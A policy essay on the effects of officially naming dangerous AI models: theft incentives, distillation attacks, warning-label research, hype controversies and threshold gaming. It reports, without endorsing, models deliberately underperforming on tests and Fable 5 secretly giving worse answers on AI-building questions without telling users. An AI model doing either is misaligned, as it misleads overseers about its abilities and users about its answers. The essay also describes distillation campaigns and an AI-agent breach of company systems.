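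In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* stated that no company met level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly level 3 in 2026 and notes that some of Anthropic's measures resemble level 4. If both are right, security improved considerably in about a year. But both are brief judgments by outside authors, and neither rests on a published audit.

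Anthropic's own description of its security is consistent with the later estimate. Its current standard, ASL-3, aims to make the company highly protected against "most attackers' attempts" at stealing weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the standard's list of these attackers, which includes criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees. The standard also covers state programmes, but only those that use broad techniques without a particular target. It does not cover a state that develops a new attack for use against Anthropic, and such a state is the kind of attacker that could act on a list of targets.

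Anthropic does not expect to be able to protect its models from theft by states on its own. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of the policy it adopted in February 2026, cites RAND's judgment that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and will need help from the national security community. In its roadmap, the company aims to make major security improvements to its systems by July 2027. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic says such goals are not "hard commitments".

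But the strongest attackers probably have the least use for a public label. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written with advice from security staff at several frontier laboratories, describes level 5 as security that can withstand an operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, using access that a state has built up over decades. Such an operation takes longer than a model stays at the frontier, so a state has to choose which companies to penetrate long before it knows which models they will have. It does not need an official list to identify OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

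A state might also want a developer's research insights. RAND warned in a later report that these are harder to protect than weights because they are more widely distributed. This gives an attacker another reason to target a company rather than a particular model. A label could still help a spy already inside the company decide which files to copy first.

So a label would most help attackers between these extremes, who are skilled enough to target a chosen company but lack good intelligence about what it has. A well-organized criminal group or a smaller state might fit this description.

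### What have intruders taken so far?

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of a model's weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. This is limited evidence of good security, because copying a file leaves the original in place. The owner may never notice the theft, or may notice and not announce it.

The best-known case since then involved Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relays Bloomberg's finding that a handful of people in a private online forum got access the day Anthropic announced the limited release. They kept using the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity. According to The Next Web, the forum was devoted to gathering information about unreleased AI models, and the users proved their access to Bloomberg with screenshots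 and a live demonstration.

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems and said it had no evidence that the intrusion had gone further. A week after the first report, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, CAL-CSIC, stated that three people had gained access and that Anthropic had revoked it.

These people got to use the model but are not reported to have copied its weights. Anthropic could cut off their access, but it could do nothing about a stolen copy.

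Publicity may have played some part in the Mythos case. The model's existence had leaked in March, and Curry (2026), in *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises 'Unprecedented' Security Concerns*, reported that the leaked documents described it as the company's most capable model yet. That would have interested people who collected information on unreleased models. But the announcement coincided with a wider release, which gave intruders more ways in. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, quotes David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, who thought that thousands of people across about 40 companies probably had access and that a leak was "bound to happen". Lindner also guessed that China had already got in.

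Anthropic had another intrusion in October, this time by outside researchers. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes how AI agents reached the company's business systems through third-party software. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that the researchers saw some sales, personnel and IT data, including pay details and internal messages. Anthropic said that the researchers had not accessed source code or model weights, and that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before they reported it. If so, the company protects its weights better than its business systems.

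Criminals did steal AI data that month from Fireworks, which provides AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that a well-known criminal group took account and billing information in the first of two breaches. In the second, intruders entered through a cloud provider, reached Fireworks' development machines, and took datasets and other AI-related data. Neither Fireworks nor its cloud provider would have appeared on a list of dangerous models.

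No government had published such a list at the time, so these cases can't show what effect a list would have. But the intruders got in through contractors, outside software and a cloud provider. They seem to have found weak points in a supply chain, and a model's name would not have helped them do that.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by training a weaker model on its answers. Developers routinely use this technique, called distillation, to make cheaper versions of their own models, but a rival can use it without permission.

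Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on a large scale, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accusations come from a competitor that also used the episode to argue for export controls, though Anthropic says it traced some of the accounts to particular researchers.

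The copiers did not need officials to tell them which model to copy. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. An official label would almost certainly have come later than that, and MiniMax would have learned nothing useful from it.

This method also works only on a model that answers questions from outsiders. A label would reveal the most about an unreleased model, but a copier would first need access to it through the developer or one of its partners. Publishing detailed reasons for a label might help copiers more than publishing the model's name. If officials explained that a released model was exceptionally good at one task, a rival could concentrate its questions on that task.

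### Would protection arrive before the name?

A designation can also make a model harder to steal if it leads the developer or the government to improve security. In the worked example, the newly labelled model is worth attacking only if the chance of success is above 6.6 percent. If the developer had already cut that chance from 10 percent to 5 percent, the thief would stay away despite the label.

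The EU's rules could make labelled models harder to steal, since they oblige developers to protect models with systemic risk against theft. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explicitly covers models in this category. Governments can also offer help that companies cannot get elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that governments have access to classified information about threats that developers lack. Because the American framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether developers get any such help when their models are designated as covered.

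But officials can do all of this privately, as they do with the owners of critical infrastructure. The only protection that depends on publication is pressure from customers, investors and journalists who ask a named developer how it guards its weights. This pressure may be real, but it starts just as thieves become more interested in the model.

The order of events is therefore crucial, and developers' own record is mixed. In 2025, Anthropic added protection first. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began introducing ASL-3 measures when its newest model did not yet require them, because it expected that a future model might. The company then released Claude Opus 4 with the measures in place.

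The leaked documents had publicly described Mythos by the end of March 2026, before Anthropic began a company-wide effort to harden its security. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the start of that effort to early April, when the security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. One reason it gives is that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. The changes included cutting the number of accounts with standing access to systems that held weights and blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

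So for at least two months, thieves could have known about Mythos while Anthropic was still making these improvements. Anthropic already had its ASL-3 protections during that time, and nobody has reported a theft of the weights. But Anthropic needed that long even though it had built the model and knew how capable it was, so an official who named a model a few weeks after testing could easily do so too early.

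Protection against the strongest states would take much longer. Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on measures that developers have to plan years ahead, such as secure buildings and specially designed chips. They want laboratories to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Their draft calls for a network with no outside connections, but Anthropic says in its roadmap that it is sceptical that isolated networks will be feasible in the next year or two.

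A government could realistically delay publishing a name until the quicker security improvements were in place, which would help against criminals and less capable states. Waiting for full protection against the most capable states would mean keeping the name secret for years, and would probably prevent few thefts because those states can identify the leading developers anyway.

### Why theft is not an issue for open-weight models

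A label cannot make an open-weight model more tempting to steal, since anyone can already download it. Hosting sites can remove the files, which stops many casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that determined people can still get them from someone who kept a copy.

An open-weight model can be stolen before its release, but a thief who read the July report on Kimi K3 and broke in at once would have had the model only a few days early. Some developers have both open-weight and closed models. OpenAI, for example, released two open-weight models in 2025 but kept its strongest ones closed. Officials would therefore have to consider the risk of theft separately for each model they named.

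## Does an official warning make a model more attractive?

An official warning could also attract people who have no intention of stealing the model. The skills that let a model attack software also make it useful to programmers, so a company choosing a model for its programmers might take the warning as a sign that the model is one of the best on the market.

Every developer claims that its models are excellent, so buyers learn little from such claims. Officials are more credible because they earn nothing from sales and can test rival models under the same conditions. When they call a model dangerous because it did well on a cyber test, they may also be certifying its quality, whatever they intended. This would help little-known companies most. OpenAI has already rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, so a government that agreed would add little to the model's reputation. But a small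 laboratory whose model appeared on the same short list would look like OpenAI's equal.

### Customers, investors, recruits and attackers

The label would probably attract some customers and deter others. A software company might want the model more, while a hospital might worry about explaining to patients or insurers why it uses something the government calls dangerous. Investors could see the label as evidence that a company has reached the frontier, but also as a sign that officials may interfere with its sales, as they did with Claude Fable 5 in June. Many researchers want to work on the most capable models, though some would refuse to join a company that builds dangerous ones.

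An official warning can make a model more attractive to would-be attackers because they want the ability it describes, other people suffer the harm, and most attackers can't carefully compare models themselves. Their main difficulty is getting past the model's safeguards.

Nobody seems to have measured any of these effects for an official list of AI models. Research on other warnings is mostly about people deciding what to watch, eat or take, so it is more useful for predicting how customers and attackers would behave than how investors and recruits would.

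### Experiments with warning labels

The best-known experiments are by the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack (1996), who studied warnings about violence on television. They showed 360 college students one-paragraph descriptions of twelve invented films (Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof, *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents*, 2012). *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit*, Wren's summary of the three experiments, reports that the warnings made students more interested in the violent films. The effect was strongest when the warning came from the Surgeon General, the US government's chief spokesperson on public health. It was also stronger among students who tend to do the opposite of what they are told.

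Bushman and Stack explained this by reactance, the urge to restore a threatened freedom, which is different from treating a label as a signal of quality. A plain statement that the film contained some violence attracted less interest than the same words followed by advice to use discretion. Students who simply liked violence could have used either label to find it, so the advice itself seems to have provoked people. Bushman found the same pattern in 2006 among 900 people aged 9 to 77. Warnings drew viewers of all ages to violent programmes and plain information did not, according to the abstract reproduced in *Are warning labels a terrible idea?* (2012).

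If AI customers behaved like these viewers, officials could avoid the problem by publishing test results without advice. But the results themselves would still attract software companies and attackers, because they signal quality. A purchasing manager is also less likely than a student to choose a product out of defiance.

The effect in the television studies may be smaller outside the laboratory. A 2003 meta-analysis by Bushman and Joanne Cantor, which Gosselt and colleagues summarize, pooled studies of television, films, games and music. The average effect size was 0.25 for male participants and close to zero (0.003) for female participants, and warnings deterred children under eight.

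Gosselt and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had exaggerated the effect by telling people very little about the product and printing the warning in capital letters between asterisks. They showed 657 Dutch pupils the real covers of unfamiliar DVDs or games, with age and content symbols of normal size. The average appeal on a ten-point scale was 6.00 with no age symbol, 6.02 when the pupil was old enough and 6.01 when the pupil was too young. Covers with content warnings scored slightly lower than covers without them (5.94 versus 6.08). With this many pupils, the researchers would almost certainly have detected an effect as big as the average in the meta-analysis.

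Customers can read a widely used AI model's benchmark scores and reviews and try it for themselves, so an official label would be one piece of information among many, like a warning on a DVD with its full cover. A model that the public knows only by name is more like the invented films, which had a bare description and a prominent warning. A label would therefore probably increase interest most in obscure or unreleased models, and those are also the models it would do most to bring to thieves' attention.

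### When warnings deter people

People pay more attention to a warning when they would suffer the harm themselves. In *Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Consumption*, Bushman (1998) offered 360 students a choice of full-fat, reduced-fat and fat-free cream cheese. One group saw no label, one saw the percentage of calories from fat, and one saw that percentage with a Surgeon General's warning about heart disease. The students who read the warning wanted to taste the full-fat cheese about as much as those who saw no label. But when the students had to choose a cheese to eat, both groups that saw labels picked lower-fat cheeses than the group that saw none.

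Bushman suggested that viewers can tell themselves television violence affects only other people, but that people can't easily believe the same about fat clogging arteries. *Effect of health warning labels on motivation towards energy-dense snack foods* similarly found that health warnings made people want snacks less. A warning about a model's ability to attack computers lacks this advantage, because most of the harm would fall on strangers.

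Warnings about unusually strong drugs are a closer comparison for misuse, because some users want a stronger drug. In 2011 health officials in British Columbia warned that high-potency heroin was causing more fatal overdoses. *'It's more about the heroin'* (2013) reports interviews with 18 people in Vancouver who were injecting heroin. Many had gone looking for the stronger drug, and nearly all said they had not changed their risky habits. The study was small and had no comparison group, so it cannot show how common this reaction was. Dealers' sales tactics, poverty and withdrawal also influenced what people did.

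A randomized study of a different drug found the opposite. Keygan, Willoughby and colleagues (2025), in *Risk communication about high‐dose MDMA*, surveyed 625 Australians who had recently taken MDMA, the main ingredient of ecstasy. They asked everyone to imagine having pills that might be unusually strong, and showed 441 of the participants an alert. The alert appeared as a Facebook post from an organization that represents people who use drugs, not from health officials. Of those who saw it, 45.4 percent said they would not take the pills, compared with 20.7 percent of the others. Changing the alert's wording made no significant difference.

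The participants only stated their intentions, and they had to imagine that they already had the pills, so the study could not show whether an alert would lead anyone to seek them out. The two results are therefore compatible. A warning may make people more careful with a product they already have, while others may learn from it which product to look for. Similarly, an accountant who already uses a labelled model might become more cautious about giving it access to company files, while a criminal might open an account because of the label.

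### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

Since at least 2019, people have accused AI developers of using warnings of danger as advertising. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly coherent passages of text, but withheld the full version, saying people might use it to produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics said OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to get attention. The argument returned in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. Entrepreneur Loop's *Is Anthropic’s “Too Dangerous to Release” Claim Just Brilliant AI Safety Marketing* called this the first such decision by a leading laboratory since GPT-2.

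Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Guardian that Anthropic had not substantiated its claims, according to Claw Times. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus wrote that Anthropic first called the model too dangerous to release, then saw its valuation jump, and two months later added some guardrails and sold the model to anyone who could pay. Agile Brand Guide's *Anthropic Mythos controversy* reports that other researchers thought the warning marked a real change in what attackers could do with AI.

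Anthropic's defenders have some good replies. A company that withholds its best product loses sales, at least if it has the computing power to serve more customers. Documents describing Mythos had already leaked in March, so silence would have left the public with rumours. The June release was also less of a reversal than Marcus suggests. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) describes the launch as the first public release of a model in this class, but the public version, Claude Fable 5, had extra safeguards and so carried less risk.

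Some AI executives also warned about AI before they had any to sell. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post, written before OpenAI was founded that December, in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. This makes it harder to dismiss all such warnings as marketing, though a sincere belief can also be good for business.

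Later tests gave more support to the claim that Mythos Preview was dangerous than to the claim that it was exceptional. AISI found that it solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could do before April 2025. The model failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment. AISI reported that a later version completed that attack in three of ten attempts and "The Last Ones" in six of ten. These tests did not cover Anthropic's claim about thousands of unknown flaws.

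Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), published four weeks after the Mythos announcement, reports that Anthropic had expected its rivals to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent on AISI's expert-level tasks, against 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview in April, a difference that could easily be chance.

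This evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic restricted Mythos to protect the public or to promote the model. It could have had both motives, and a true claim of danger is better advertising than a false one because independent testers will confirm it. The timing Marcus points to doesn't show that the warning raised Anthropic's valuation either. Investors were also learning that Anthropic had a very capable model, and they might have valued the company as highly if it had only announced the test scores.

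### Demand for Claude after the Pentagon's action

In the clearest case of demand rising after a government label, the label followed a dispute over military use and had nothing to do with dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

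US downloads of the Claude app rose 37 percent that day and another 51 percent the next, doubling the daily total, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by AI CERTs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude had overtaken ChatGPT in US phone downloads for the first time. On March 2, Claude had about 149,000 downloads and ChatGPT 124,000, according to Appfigures estimates in ChatAI's *Claude App Downloads Jump as Anthropic’s Pentagon Clash Draws Attention*. The same article reports that the Claude app had 11.3 million daily users, up from about 5 million at the beginning of February. Anthropic said more than a million people were signing up each day that week (Fortune, 2026).

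Some of this growth began before the designation. Tech Digest reports that Claude was outside the top 100 in Apple's US app store at the end of January and climbed steadily through February. Anthropic said paid subscriptions had more than doubled since the start of the year, but it gave that figure within days of the designation, so many of those customers had probably subscribed before it.

Anthropic also lost its Pentagon contract, and Fortune reported that it was losing large partnerships with defence contractors. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) said the long-term effect on the business was unclear. Downloads are a poor measure of it, because most new users of a free app pay nothing, while a defence contractor can pay for thousands of employees to use Claude.

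Sympathy for Anthropic explains Claude's new users better than attraction to danger does. Hegseth's designation concerned Anthropic as a supplier and gave consumers no reason to think Claude had become more capable. 9to5Mac noted that Claude's rise did not follow a new feature, and one of the site's readers commented that they had downloaded it because Anthropic "stood up to the Pentagon". Some social media users also called for a boycott of ChatGPT after OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. The dispute may have impressed a few people by showing that the military used Claude, but The Philadelphia Inquirer said it also raised doubts about whether chatbots were good enough for war.

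A neutral government list would be much duller than any of these episodes. OpenAI and Anthropic issued the warnings about GPT-2 and Mythos themselves, and the Pentagon acted during a public quarrel. A list that officials updated every few months, with several companies on it, might attract little attention after the first edition. Researchers could test whether listing affects demand by comparing models just above and just below the threshold, as Johnson compared employers with fines on either side of OSHA's cutoff for press releases.

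### Would naming weak safeguards carry less prestige?

A developer's sales staff might quote an official warning that said "Model X can attack a company network without human help". They would be much less likely to quote one that said "Model X helped a tester attack a company network in eight of ten attempts, using an ordinary customer account". The second warning describes a failure of the safeguards, which most investors and recruits would find embarrassing and many customers would want the developer to fix.

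An official warning would not embarrass the developer with everyone, because some legitimate customers dislike safeguards. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the model gave worse answers to questions about building highly capable AI and didn't tell users it was doing so. *Behold Mythos!* reports that this angered developers and researchers, and that Anthropic quickly changed the model to tell users when it refused a request or passed it to a weaker model. The secrecy caused much of the anger, but customers who think models refuse too much might see "weak safeguards" as a recommendation.

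An official warning would certainly make a model more attractive to attackers. They would learn from a warning about capability that the model is powerful, and from one about safeguards that it will carry out harmful requests, which may be more useful to know. With a closed model, officials could reduce this problem by giving the developer time to repair the safeguards before they publish the warning, as security researchers often do when they find a flaw in software. A delay would not help with an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, and the warning would remain useful to attackers as long as the model was worth using.

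## Would developers change their models or their tests to avoid or win the label?

Developers have a reason to avoid an official label if they expect it to scare off customers, and to seek it if they expect it to attract them. But they would have reasons to avoid designation even if governments never published the names. Designation brings duties in the EU to test models, report incidents and guard against theft, and it can delay a release in the United States.

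A developer that accepts the duties but dislikes the publicity could ask the European Commission to keep its model's name off the public list as confidential business information. A developer that wants to escape the duties would have to change the model or what officials know about it. It would still have that motive if the list were secret, though developers would no longer have publicity to avoid.

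### Ways to stay out of the category

The most obvious way to avoid the EU category is to train a model with slightly less computation than the threshold.

A developer can also divide the work between models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) block some versions of this. A developer that merges the weights of two models has to add up the compute that trained both. If it privately generates 100 samples of training data and keeps the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100. But it doesn't have to count the compute that trained the model generating the data. A company could therefore train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, keep it for research, and release a smaller one trained on its answers with only 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The smaller model might have much of the larger one's ability, but the EU would not presume that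 it had high impact capabilities. The larger model might escape too, because it was used for research and never reached the market.

Developers might also change when they release a model. Those that put a model on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission. This gave a company with a nearly finished model a reason to release it in July 2025. A developer might instead wait for its rivals to catch up, so that its model no longer ranked among the most advanced. But it has to notify the Commission so early that it has little control over when officials first compare its model with its rivals' models.

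A developer that knew the exact tasks in a capability test could tune its model to them, and the score would then be weak evidence of how the model handled similar tasks elsewhere. Some models may also deliberately perform below their real ability on a test, so a low score does not prove that a model lacks an ability.

Developers can most easily avoid the American label by not submitting a model to the voluntary framework, although the government could still test the model after its release.

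### A 10 percent cut

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 100 billion weights on about 18.3 trillion tokens, which would take 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Cutting the data to 16.5 trillion tokens would reduce the total by 10 percent to 0.99 × 10^25, just below the 10^25 threshold for the EU presumption. The model would probably be almost as capable, and almost as dangerous, as originally planned.

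The developer would struggle to stay below the threshold for long, because any further training counts toward the total and only 10^23 FLOP remain. A cluster of 10,000 chips that could complete the whole run in 29 days would use that up in about seven hours. The European Commission expects developers below the threshold to track compute throughout a model's life and to notify it if the total exceeds the threshold. The developer would therefore have to cut its initial training compute further or give up most later improvements.

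The 10 percent cut is also smaller than the error the Commission tolerates. Developers' estimates need to be accurate only to within 30 percent, so a reported figure of 0.99 × 10^25 is acceptable if the true one is between about 0.69 and 1.29 × 10^25. A developer could therefore use the full 1.1 × 10^25 and still report 0.99 × 10^25. But the rules require it to use its best judgment and record its assumptions, so it may not pick a number just because it is convenient.

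Even if the cut is genuine, the Commission can designate the model individually. The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes this power as a complement to the threshold and says such decisions should rest on an overall assessment. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists criteria that include the number of weights, the size or quality of the training data and the amount of compute. A compute total of 0.99 × 10^25 would therefore count in favour of designation.

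The developer mostly gains time. The duties would apply at once to a model above the threshold, but for a model below it, the Commission has to find the model, gather evidence and make a decision, and the duties begin only when it informs the developer. A developer that used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and kept quiet would be much worse off, because the Commission could fine it and the duties would apply from the date the model crossed the threshold.

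When the Commission issued its guidelines in July 2025, it had not adopted benchmarks for measuring high-impact capabilities directly, and it treated compute as the only trigger for notification. That October its scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, published six studies that could support broader criteria. They cover compute, capabilities, safety benchmarks and how many people a model reaches.

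The largest developers have little reason to reduce their training compute to avoid the threshold. A company planning to use 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have to cut its run by 80 percent to get down to 10^25, which would ruin the model commercially. Developers already close to the threshold are the most likely to try it.

### Banks near $10 billion

American banks have faced a similar choice since Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010. According to *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, banks with more than $10 billion in assets faced annual stress tests, examinations by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and limits on the fees they earned from card payments. None of these rules labelled a bank as dangerous, so these banks are useful evidence of how companies respond to duties alone.

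Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, found that banks grew more slowly as they approached $10 billion in assets, mainly by taking in fewer new deposits. They also earned a lower return on assets during this period. Most held back only temporarily. Of 93 banks that reached $8 billion before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. Banks that decided to cross often did so by buying another bank, and they bought larger and riskier ones than before.

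Later figures fit this pattern. Marsh and Jacobs (2026), in *What Explains Bank Asset Growth Since the Global Financial Crisis?*, counted 61 banks that had less than $10 billion in assets in 2010 and more than that by the end of 2024. The 57 that remained below $50 billion typically grew by 9.9 percent a year, but by only 4.6 percent after adjusting for mergers. Mergers made little difference to the growth of banks that never crossed $10 billion. The threshold was irrelevant to most banks, since 95 percent had $6 billion or less.

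An AI developer might go well past a threshold in the same way. The EU imposes the same duties on a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP as on one trained with 3 × 10^25, so a developer that has accepted those duties has little reason to stop just above the threshold. The threshold could therefore encourage some developers to train smaller models and others to train much larger ones.

Companies can also exaggerate what the duties cost them. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, estimated the cost of the Dodd-Frank rules from the number of banks that clustered just below the thresholds, reasoning that a bank will give up profitable growth only if it expects the rules to cost more than the growth would earn. They found that the costs were substantial but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates. Researchers could look for a similar cluster of AI models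 just below 10^25 FLOP, but only if developers disclosed their training compute.

### Banks that shrink in December

Regulators publish the names of "global systemically important banks", whose failure could damage the world's financial system. These banks must have extra capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Regulators score each bank on 13 indicators and sort the listed banks into levels. Moving up a level typically raises the capital requirement by 0.5 to 1 percent of the bank's risk-weighted assets. Most of the scores depend on year-end figures, so a bank can lower its score by shrinking for a few days in December.

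Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, tested whether banks do this by comparing banks close to the boundary between two levels with banks further away, using data on 70 large banks from 2010 to 2022. The two groups behaved broadly alike until the capital rules took effect in 2016. After that, the banks near a boundary cut their derivatives contracts much more at the end of the year. Naylor and colleagues attributed about €30 trillion of the yearly fall in the contracts' face value to the rules, roughly half the total. Their later summary, *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (2024), puts the effect at 3 to 5 percent of global activity. These derivatives account for less than 7 percent of a bank's score, so even a minor indicator can distort behaviour on a large scale.

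Pliszka and Schlam, in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, found that listed banks cut their exposures at year-end about twice as strongly as other large banks did, then rebuilt them more strongly in January. Naylor and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2014 and 2020 up to 13 banks had lower capital requirements because of year-end reductions, and that three avoided being listed.

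Avoiding publicity probably isn't the main motive, because many of the boundaries separate two levels within the list. A bank that dips below one of these can hold less capital but stays on the list. This is further evidence that keeping the names secret would not stop companies from gaming a designation.

An AI developer could submit one version of a model for testing and release a more capable one later. The EU reduces this problem by treating all of a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model. Officials who rely on capability tests would have to test the released version and retest it after major updates.

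### Zalando's disputed customers

Companies can also dispute how officials measure them. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on "very large online platforms", those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In April 2023 the European Commission designated Zalando, an online fashion shop, after counting more than 83 million users.

Zalando claimed that only about 30 million of its visitors should count. It sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, and the law treats it as a platform only for the other sellers' goods, so it based its figure on their share of sales. The judges sided with the Commission because Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen other sellers' products, so the Commission could assume that all of them had (General Court of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation*, 2025).

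Zalando said it would appeal and complained that the lack of a common method for counting users made the law's application "incoherent" and "uneven" (Euronews, 2025). This was a dispute about measurement, and nothing suggests that Zalando changed its business to stay below the threshold. But the case shows that the count of users can be imprecise even when the threshold is precise. It also gives companies a reason to keep good records, since Zalando lost partly because it lacked them.

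### When being listed pays

Gaming can also fill a list with entries that don't belong. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) asked states to help compile the National Asset Database, an inventory of important sites that terrorists might attack. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Progress in Developing the National Asset Database* (2006) found that the database had grown from 160 sites in 2003 to 77,069 by January 2006. Its entries included Old MacDonald's petting zoo, a Mule Day Parade, a business called Amish Country Popcorn and a beach at the end of a street. Indiana had 8,591 entries, more than any other state, while New York had 5,687 and California 3,212. New York had only 2 percent of the banking and finance entries.

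The inspector general mostly blamed vague instructions for the unimportant sites on the list. In 2003 DHS told states little more than to consider anything whose loss would be catastrophic, and in 2004 it encouraged them to submit whatever they thought important. It then accepted every site they sent. The inspector general also found evidence that states and other contributors had submitted some sites for reasons other than their importance, which may have included getting federal money. But some states showed restraint. Florida, for example, left out its schools, although they serve as shelters in natural disasters.

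The database also affected grants less than critics assumed. Officials made only limited use of it in 2005, partly because they didn't trust it, though they used it more in 2006. DHS told the inspector general that the database was an inventory from which it drew shorter lists of critical sites. One of those lists had about 600 entries, according to the Congressional Research Service. DHS stopped using the database in 2006, and its replacement was still unfinished three years later, Nextgov (2009) reported.

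A developer that wanted the prestige of the EU label could buy more computation. If its model had taken 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the same cluster of 10,000 chips could push it past the threshold in less than two days, even if the extra training barely improved the model's abilities. To get a high score on a capability test, a developer could add old test problems to its training data. The American label might also attract some of the hospitals and small banks that the order is meant to help.

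The duties should discourage most developers from seeking a label only for prestige. An entry in the National Asset Database put no legal obligations on a site's owner, so a state lost nothing by adding a petting zoo. A developer on the EU list has to pay for tests, security and incident reports. If a government published names without attaching duties, more developers would probably want to be on its list. It would need to choose the models by its own tests instead of accepting nominations as DHS did.

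### Would secret criteria work better?

Developers can't aim just below a threshold if they don't know where it is. This is the best argument for the classified American benchmarks, but secrecy prevents some kinds of gaming much better than others.

| What a developer might do | Would secret criteria prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Train just under a threshold | Mostly, because the developer would have to guess how much to cut |
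| Divide work between models | Partly, because the developer would not know how officials add up the parts |
| Tune a model to the test | Mostly, unless the tasks leak or closely resemble public ones |
| Time a release to precede new duties | No, because developers have to know when duties begin |
| Keep a model internal or decline to submit it | No, because this doesn't depend on the criteria |

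Decisions about which models qualify also tend to reveal secret thresholds. The American order lets developers ask whether a model qualifies. Suppose a developer thinks the threshold corresponds to a score between 40 and 80 on a similar public test. If it asks about a model that scored 60, the answer halves the range. After three well-chosen questions the range would be 5 points wide, provided the two tests track each other closely. A large company with many models could learn more this way than a small one with a single model.

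Secrecy also makes the rules harder to follow. A developer that doesn't know the threshold can't plan for the consequences of crossing it, such as a delayed release, or tell whether officials have made a mistake. Zalando lost its case, but it knew the threshold, could submit its own number and received a court's reasons for rejecting that number. A developer that the NSA designates under a classified threshold has none of these advantages.

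Published criteria have the opposite weakness. *Over the Line*, a Congressional Research Service report on bank regulation, warns that a rule based on a single yes-or-no criterion can create distorting "cliff" effects. A developer that increases its training compute from 0.99 to 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP takes on all the EU duties at once, though its model has barely changed. Using several criteria, or increasing duties in steps, would reduce this effect but make the rule harder to understand.

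Bank regulators have generally responded to gaming by measuring more often, while keeping their formulas public. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, has proposed averaging banks' figures over the year and would prefer daily data, according to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*. There is some evidence that measuring more often reduces gaming. Naylor and colleagues describe research on a separate capital rule, which some countries applied to daily averages while the EU let banks use quarter-end figures. EU banks withdrew from short-term lending markets at the end of the quarter significantly more than banks elsewhere.

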